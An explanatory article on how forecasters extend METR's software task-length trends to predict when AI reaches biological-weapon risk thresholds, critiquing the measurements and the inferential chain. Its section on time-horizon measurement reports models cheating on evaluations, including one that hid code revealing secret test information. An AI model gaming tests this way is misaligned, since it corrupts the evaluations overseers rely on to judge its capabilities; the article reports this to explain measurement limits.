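# Software capability trends as forecasts of other AI capabilities, and their weakness as proxies for biological risk

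## The question, and the steps between a software score and a biological threshold

Forecasters often predict when dangerous AI capabilities will arrive by extending a trend from software. For several years, the length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled every few months. A forecaster picks a task length that seems long enough for serious scientific work, works out when the trend will reach it, and treats that date as when AI models will be able to help people make biological weapons.

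Suppose that the best model completes two-hour software tasks half the time, and that this length doubles every four months. Eight-hour tasks are then two doublings, or eight months, away. If the forecaster also believes that a biologist who could hand a model eight-hour pieces of work would be able to develop a new pathogen, they would forecast that capability in eight months too. The software forecast rests on measurement, but the link between eight-hour programming tasks and developing a pathogen rests on the forecaster's judgement.

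The usual source for the trend is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, posts its results. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that METR estimates a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it indicates how hard the task is rather than how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

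### Why forecast biology from software at all

Most of the data on trends in AI capabilities come from software tasks. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. A new model attempts each task six times, and a full evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR has to pay skilled professionals to find out how long most of the tasks take, but it can reuse those times for every later model. Its series starts with models from 2019.

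Biology has no comparable series. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The only tests they could easily compare between companies and over time were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), 50% at OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and 80% at Google DeepMind. Most of the public ones had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Models were mostly below human experts on these benchmarks in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025, and a trend line through such scores reaches the ceiling after about two years.

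Much of the remaining evidence is private. Some of it comes from uplift trials, in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. In one such trial, for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the internet-only baseline as 25% and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that, or 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so outsiders could not tell what the figure meant. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but they doubt that this explains leaving out information such as the score range. They found no public information from four of the eight companies on whether they ran biological tests.

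Tests that involve physical work are the slowest and most expensive. Computational (in silico) biology tasks, such as answering questions, designing or analysing, are done wholly on a computer. In a wet lab, people handle living material and reagents, and much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. When Ho and Berg wrote, the companies' published evaluations included no wet-lab trials, and the two thought cost was a likely reason.

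Software scores therefore serve as a proxy, measured in place of something harder to measure. Developers take a similar approach. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out its rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic says it will test for automated research first in AI research and development, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess" than others. When it first added a threshold for AI research, in October 2024, it also suggested that the ability might be an early warning of automated research in other fields. METR's example safety policy for developers uses a related idea, placing a general capability threshold ahead of the thresholds for particular hazards, such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

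Software scores can serve as an early warning, because a sharp rise gives a developer a reason to run the expensive biological tests now. They would have to be a much better proxy to predict when a model will reach a particular biological capability.

### What the forecasts try to date

These forecasts are usually about when a model will reach a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment. If a model has, for example, biological skills that could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company should introduce stricter protections against misuse and theft.

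OpenAI and Anthropic each define two biological thresholds. The lower one concerns known weapons and people with little training, and the upper one concerns new weapons. OpenAI defines its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic defines its own in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, and calls them CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological".

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
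|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model runs the tools and equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, without human intervention, take a regulated or new biological threat through the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | No baseline given |
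| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

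In both policies, a novice is someone with some technical training, so neither lower threshold concerns laypeople. "Expert" covers a wider range of people. Anthropic's well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, but it lacks a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. It tests mainly for biology and uses the results as indicators for chemistry too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

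Both companies have changed these definitions, Anthropic more than OpenAI. OpenAI's first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had four levels from low to critical and treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category. The April 2025 version kept only High and Critical, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of areas for further research. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements, repeated the biological wording almost unchanged as Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN risks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was responding to a model that had come near the Critical level in cybersecurity, but the rewrite could change the biological definitions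 too.

Many forecasts still use Anthropic's older labels, CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. CB-1 keeps almost all the wording of CBRN-3, the novice threshold, but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. The upper threshold has changed in substance. When Anthropic added it in March 2025, it concerned substantially helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By the spring of 2026 it concerned moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026 Anthropic revised it again, and the test is now whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, Anthropic regards this as a clarification. On a plain reading, the new test is harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team a good deal and still be unable to replace a specialist the team lacks. A 2025 forecast of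 when models would reach CBRN-4 therefore predicted a different event from the one CB-2 now describes.

Even with the threshold's wording fixed, people can disagree about when a model has met it, because it's unclear how much help is "meaningful". The blog AI Lab Watch complained, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Models could easily reach those two levels years apart. The tests don't settle the matter either. In its governance framework, OpenAI calls its pre-release evaluations "proxies" and writes that some of them can help rule a threshold out, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. Ho and Berg similarly concluded that a poor score on the public benchmarks is good evidence of low risk, but that a high score is ambiguous.

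None of the four definitions contains a number of hours. OpenAI and Anthropic describe what a person, a team or an automated laboratory could achieve, so anyone who starts from a time horizon has to convert it into those terms. The conversion is probably easiest to justify for the part of OpenAI's Critical level in which a model completes a whole engineering cycle on its own, because that is long, unaided work of the general kind that METR tries to measure. It looks much harder to justify for the novice thresholds, where the model explains and troubleshoots while somebody else does the work by hand. A model's skill at that might not track its software time horizon.

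### The chain of inferences

Getting from a software score to a dated biological threshold takes six steps, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. From a software score to a trend. The forecaster assumes that the time horizon measures the same thing in each new model, and that it will keep growing at the rate of the recent past.
2. From software to other fields. Models that get better at programming must also get better at other kinds of work, including work where no program can mark the result.
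3. From general skill to computational biology. Broad improvement has to show up in the biological questions, designs and analyses that matter for weapons, which are a small and unusual part of biology.
4. From computational biology to the bench. A correct answer on a screen must help someone in a wet lab to get a physical result.
5. From capability to risk. Somebody with the intention, the money and the materials must get access to the model, get past its safeguards and carry the work through without being caught.
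6. From all of these to a date. The forecaster has to say how many hours of software work correspond to the threshold, and how much delay the earlier steps add.

OpenAI separates out the fifth step by listing each capability apart from the harm it might lead to. The High threshold describes what a model can do for a novice. The harm listed beside it, a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state actors using known agents, also depends on how many such actors there are and what other obstacles they face.

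A forecaster can be fairly confident of each step and still have a weak conclusion. If each of the first five steps has an 80% chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 33% (0.8⁵). This calculation is simplified, because the real chances are surely not independent and a step can hold only in part, in which case the capability arrives later than the software trend suggests.

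### Same level, same rate, same direction

How much later AI's biological capabilities arrive depends on what carries over from software. People who say that biology "follows" software may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that models can do tasks of the same length in both fields, so a model that can do eight-hour software tasks can also do eight-hour biology tasks. If that is true, a forecaster can read the date when models will reach a biological threshold directly from the software chart.

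A weaker claim is that the horizon in biology may be shorter than in software but doubles at the same rate. If it is *k* times shorter and both horizons double every *d* months, biology reaches any given task length *d* × log₂(*k*) months after software does. With a doubling time of four months, a tenfold gap means a delay of about 13 months, a hundredfold gap about 27 months, and a thousandfold gap about 40.

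If the rates differ, the size of the gap is no longer enough to predict when a field will catch up. A field that is ten times behind software when software reaches eight hours, and that doubles every eight months instead of every four, needs about 27 months to reach eight hours. A field that is a hundred times behind but doubles every four months needs the same time. A single comparison with software cannot distinguish either case from a field that will catch up next year. Distinguishing them requires measuring the same field at several dates, on tasks that skilled people have timed.

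METR's findings bear on the first two claims. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. This is fair evidence for a similar rate in the fields it examined, and strong evidence against assuming the same level outside software. By the formula above, a gap of three orders of magnitude corresponds to more than three years of progress, even if the rate is the same.

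The weakest claim is that models which improve at software also tend to improve at biology. This is hard to dispute for questions answered on a computer, given that models overtook experts on one biological benchmark after another between 2023 and 2025. But the shared trend does not show when models will cross a biological threshold. They may have crossed it before anyone tested for it, or they may not reach it for another decade.

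## How the software time horizon is measured, and what it covers

The software trend is measured on 228 tasks that METR calls Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which replaced an earlier set of 170 in January 2026. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* outlines the three collections that make up the set. SWAA has 66 very short tasks in operating computer software, HCAST has 157 harder ones in software engineering and related work, and RE-Bench has five in machine learning research. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

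### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times paid professionals on its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It typically collects about four attempts per task, drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR had too few usable attempts for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

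METR then connects a model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work step by step, and runs it on every task several times. Besides the automatic scoring, reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, for example by finding the expected answer in hidden files, and rescore those runs.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and fails:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

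Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. METR picks the *h* and β that best fit the results, giving less weight to tasks that resemble many others in the set. Each time the task length doubles, *x* falls by β. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50% whatever the slope.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6. On a 200-minute task, *x* is −0.6 and the predicted success rate is about 35%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so *x* has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than 100 minutes. That makes the 80% time horizon about 20 minutes. The same curve predicts 20% success on tasks of a little over eight hours. (Some analysts write the formula with natural logarithms,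 in which case this β becomes 0.87. Putting 0.6 into their version would give an 80% horizon of 10 minutes.)

If the slope were 0.2, a model with the same 100-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of less than a minute. If the slope were near zero, the model would do about as well on day-long tasks as on short ones, and task length would be of little use for predicting difficulty.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 imply a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. A forecaster who thinks dangerous work needs 80% reliability must therefore wait for the 80% horizon to grow about tenfold to reach 12 hours, which takes more than a year at one doubling every four months. The data are too limited to measure horizons at much higher reliability. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original work, estimates in a 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations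 of time horizon*, that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes a person therefore doesn't tell you whether a particular model can do it, even when that time is close to the model's horizon.

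### How fast the horizon grows

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding, not an assumption of the method. In March 2025, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two.

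The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the trend line's start date. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, and the last column gives the equivalent growth per year.

| Period | Doubling time, old task set | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

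The often-quoted "seven months" is the doubling time for 2019–2025. The TH1.1 figure for that period still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR didn't run those models on the new tasks. The faster rates since 2023 and since 2024 are estimated from few models, since TH1.1 had only 11 record-setting models at the time. METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no interval for the doubling time since 2024.

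Changing the tasks also changed the estimated growth rates. Under TH1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulties, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

Later estimates of the doubling time are around four months, the figure given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage from November. Kwa notes that the time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, a doubling every three and a half months. He still regards the long-run doubling time of six to seven months as one of the most important results. He also passes on a colleague's warning that most of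 the long tasks have no human timings, so if METR's estimates of their length are systematically wrong, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Four months seems a fair central figure for recent models. But a forecaster who uses it should also show the results for three and seven months, because the data support each figure, depending on the starting point.

### Where the measurements run out

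In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described the set as "nearly saturated". When a model passes most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimated time horizon depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve.

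Alexander Barry measured this effect in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR (2026). Like other models, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks. The logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it. When Barry altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was strictly better.

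The error that METR corrected in March 2026 worked in a similar way. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

Barry went through several other choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently:

- Other curve shapes lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.
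- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours. Most other models change by 5–10%. The difference comes almost entirely from a handful of RE-Bench tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Human times are noisy. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of METR's estimates within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably there partly because their times are too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

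Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models are probably somewhat too high. The revised estimates generally stay within METR's wide confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of the statistical choices.

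Errors of this size affect the trend less than they affect any single measurement. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of METR's rates. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, and Kwa argues that with such a wide range, even fairly large errors in human times would hardly change the doubling time. An error that affected only the longest tasks would matter more, because it would bend the recent end of the trend line, which is the part that forecasters extend.

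Cheating is a bigger problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had run on the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
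|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR considers none of them robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also be evidence that the trend continued.

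METR has since changed what it tests. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) used only five tasks, including a version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly and a task that involved rating philosophical and other conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, contains METR's first update of the time horizon chart since May. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks should let METR measure longer time horizons, but they also make it more dependent on estimated times, since few people will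 sit through a timed task lasting weeks.

### Whether human time is the right scale

A horizon in hours is only useful for forecasting if the hours track how hard a task is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They instead estimated this relationship from the data, using one flexible curve for all the models. In their fuller analysis, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task based on which models passed it, much as exam designers do with test questions.

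Difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans over most of the range, so METR's assumption is roughly right. But it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the critique hardly changes the latest horizons. It does affect the trend since 2023, which starts inside the flat stretch with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed was easier to achieve than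 it looks.

Tasks longer than 30 hours matter more for forecasts, but there are no data on them. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why these tasks should follow the straight line. If week-long and month-long tasks are about equally hard for models, horizons will jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply between those lengths, horizons could stall there even while models keep improving at the same pace.

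They also gave each model an ability score that was not converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). This supports using the chart to track how fast models are improving on these tasks, but gives less support to reading the vertical axis literally as hours of human work. Forecasters rely on that literal reading when they choose, say, a one-month horizon as the point of danger.

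A human-based scale also doesn't work for every set of software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and a model's success rate, even though pay should be a decent guide to the hours an engineer needs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why the two weren't correlated.

### What the curve cannot show about failure

Some analysts have tried to infer from the curve how a model's risk of failure changes as it works through a task. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the risk is constant for each minute of human-equivalent work, which would give every model a half-life. After others fitted more flexible curves, he concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as the task goes on. If so, a model that got through the first few days of a long project would have a good chance of finishing it.

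*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on the harder half of tasks, and with every ten hours on the easier half. The risk of failure is then constant within every task. Yet the average success rate drops by about 22% between one-hour and two-hour tasks, and by only about 7% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks. The risk appears to decline in the averages because almost all the successes at ten hours are on the easier tasks.

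According to Zhao, if a model's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is compatible with a risk that rises, falls or stays constant. In the worked example above, the 80% horizon (20 minutes) is a fifth of the 50% horizon (100 minutes), so the curve is compatible with all three.

Repeated runs help show whether a model's results depend more on differences between tasks or on luck during a run. If a model passes the same tasks every time and fails the others every time, the differences between tasks matter more. METR's data suggest this, since every run had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, where Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao compared how often models pass a task once with how often they pass it twice, and found no clear evidence of a falling risk of failure for any model. For the five leading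 models in METR's older data, the results pointed towards a rising risk.

The evidence for a rising risk is weak, though. In the TH1.1 data, it disappears when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. It also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a long task begins like a short one. Testing this properly would require running models on the same task at several lengths. Until someone does, a forecaster has no good reason to assume that models that can work for a day will find the rest of a month-long project easier.

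### The kind of work the tasks represent

METR's caveats are mostly about how clean its tasks are. Each task comes with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and needs no knowledge of an existing project. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that someone already familiar with the work would probably be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. In METR's original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test.

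Kwa thinks some overestimation is almost unavoidable. AI companies train models on many tasks that a program can score, so any automatically scored test resembles what the models have practised. The November update fits this explanation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

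In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is weak evidence about the rate of growth, because four months is only about one doubling time and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic. His claim that models handle shorter tasks is better supported, because it agrees with what METR found when it tried messier tasks and stricter marking.

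The limits get more serious as horizons reach months, where many forecasts put the danger. All the tasks in METR's original set are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve working with other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback that an employee gets from a manager. He concluded that the question has no right answer, because METR then had no tasks in which a model and a person work together over several exchanges.

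## Task-length trends outside software

METR's claim that other fields show similar exponential growth at different levels comes from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study it published in July 2025. METR calculated time horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Each benchmark had scores for many leading models and at least a rough indication of how long its tasks take people.

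### From published scores to time horizons

For most of the benchmarks, METR used the same logistic curve as for software, with a correction for guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so its curve should level off at 25% instead of zero:

success rate = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *c* is the chance of guessing right, and *x* depends on the task length, the horizon and the slope, as before. When a four-option question is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is 62.5%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. For open questions *c* is zero, which gives the original curve.

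METR also adjusted for human failures where it had the data. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, so METR divided the human times by 0.72. This approximates the total time people would spend on a task before one of them succeeded.

For some benchmarks, METR had scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, so it could estimate both the time horizon and the slope (β). It excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models. At 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and METR considered that relationship between length and failure too weak for a time horizon to mean much.

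Other leaderboards gave only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and β. For these, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the score. When METR tested this method on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of its original estimates and usually within 25%.

The shortcut is less reliable when the horizon is far from the typical task length. Suppose a model scores 90% on a set of ten-minute tasks. Assuming a β of 0.6 gives a horizon of about two hours, but the horizon is about 27 hours if the true β is 0.3, and about 36 minutes if it's 1.2.

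### Similar growth, different levels

| Field | Main benchmarks | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and coding | GPQA Diamond, MATH, mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | About 50 to 200 minutes, or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
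| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Software's horizon of about 100 minutes and doubling time of about four months were in the middle of the range for intellectual fields. These findings are good evidence that the exponential trend is not an accident of METR's own tasks.

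The study doesn't support a common level or rate, however. The doubling time was about three months for practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. For Tesla, METR counted an hour on the road without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, using figures from a website that combines surveys with data from drivers' apps. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data, so the 20 months describe Tesla's product better than self-driving as a whole.

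Video length hardly predicted difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its accuracy would fall to 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires no more steps than one about a short video. It also found no clear relationship between difficulty and the length of the footage needed for the answer. Reporting a horizon of 17 hours would be misleading, because that figure would come almost entirely from how slowly accuracy falls as videos get longer.

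### Converting a gap into a delay

A 50-fold gap is log₂(50), or 5.6 doublings. If task length in the lagging field doubles every four months, the field will reach any given length about 23 months after software does. That agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The table gives the lag in months for other gaps and doubling times.

| Gap when software reaches the target | Lagging field doubles every 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 20 months |
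|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 16 | 21 | 37 | 106 |
| 50-fold | 17 | 23 | 40 | 113 |
| 100-fold | 20 | 27 | 47 | 133 |

How far a field lags in time depends more on its doubling time than on the size of the capability gap. Widening the gap from 40-fold to 100-fold adds five months at a four-month doubling time, while lengthening the lagging field's doubling time from four months to seven adds well over a year.

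If another field also improves more slowly than software, its delay grows as the target task gets longer. Suppose software has a time horizon of one hour today, the other field's is one-fiftieth of that, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. Software needs 7.4 doublings, which take about two and a half years at four months each. The other field needs 13 doublings, so it reaches the target about two years after software if it also doubles every four months, and about five years after if it doubles every seven.

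### Why long horizons left short jobs undone

These delays are for reaching a time horizon on a benchmark, and even then people may be unable to hand over work of that length to a model. Epoch AI made this point in its 2025 "ten-minute AGI" argument, asking why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if the best models could do hour-long tasks.

Its first finding was that horizons depend on the field. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu had pointed out that if forecasters had measured horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would have seemed capable of work lasting hours or days, and modern chess programs would have horizons of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but it shows that a horizon measured in one field can be a very misleading guide to others.

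The second answer was reliability. At the time, the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Extending the curve to 99% gave a horizon of less than a minute, although METR's data can't support an estimate at that success rate.

The third reason was a lack of context. A model can write a good email but may have no information about whether the sender wants the job on offer, when they are free or what they agreed in a meeting last week. Benchmark instructions include all this information. Epoch AI concedes that it's hard to say how much each reason matters. Faster growth in benchmark horizons does least to fix the lack of context, since the missing information is often not written down.

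### How far the evidence reaches

METR could only study fields where someone had already built a benchmark and many models had scores. Kwa writes in his note for METR that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. A field that is about to improve is therefore more likely to get a benchmark, and a field where every model scores zero produces no trend line. Self-driving was the only field METR measured without a benchmark, and it improved the slowest. This is only one case, but it fits the suspicion that trends based on benchmarks overstate the rate of progress.

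Most of the fields were also ones where AI was already good. METR notes that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. It had too little data on fields with short horizons to tell whether they tend to catch up or stagnate.

Many of the human times were guesses. Kwa timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark and solved 24. For the coding contests in LiveCodeBench, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems. Using those times, the models' success rate fell much more steeply with task length than on METR's software tasks. For the slopes to match, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, rather than the five times he assumed. A constant error in the human times would change the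 estimated time horizons but not their doubling time, while an error in the spread of the human times would change both.

None of the nine benchmarks tests laboratory work. The closest to biology is GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the method started to fail on it. GPT-4 Turbo did noticeably worse on questions that take experts longer, but the time experts needed was only weakly related to how well the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. METR suggests that errors in the answer key may be part of the reason, since a model that knows nearly everything would then fail mainly on the faulty questions, however long they take experts.

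METR listed dangerous-capability benchmarks as future work and named ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory protocols. What it needed was reliable data on how long the questions take people. By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a time horizon for ProtocolQA, although several groups have done related work:

- *LABBench2* (2026) introduced a successor, ProtocolQA2, with longer and more complex protocols.
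- *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave participants up to 1.5 hours for each question in a set that included ProtocolQA.
- *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on biological tasks relevant to security, paid experienced biologists $200 for each finished task and gave them up to five hours.

A time limit gives only an upper bound on how long a task takes. To fit a time horizon, researchers would need to record how long each task actually took, on tasks that range from minutes to days. Existing biology benchmarks also have few long tasks. *BixBench3* (2026), a new set of long computational biology tasks, describes its predecessors as generally short, while one software benchmark already has tasks that would take experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours.

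### Computer use in 2026

Computer use is the best test of whether a lagging field catches up, because METR measured a clear gap there and others have kept testing models on it. When Epoch AI wrote its essay, the top score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld was 42.5%, and Epoch expected models to pass 85% by the end of 2025. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a revised version of the benchmark.

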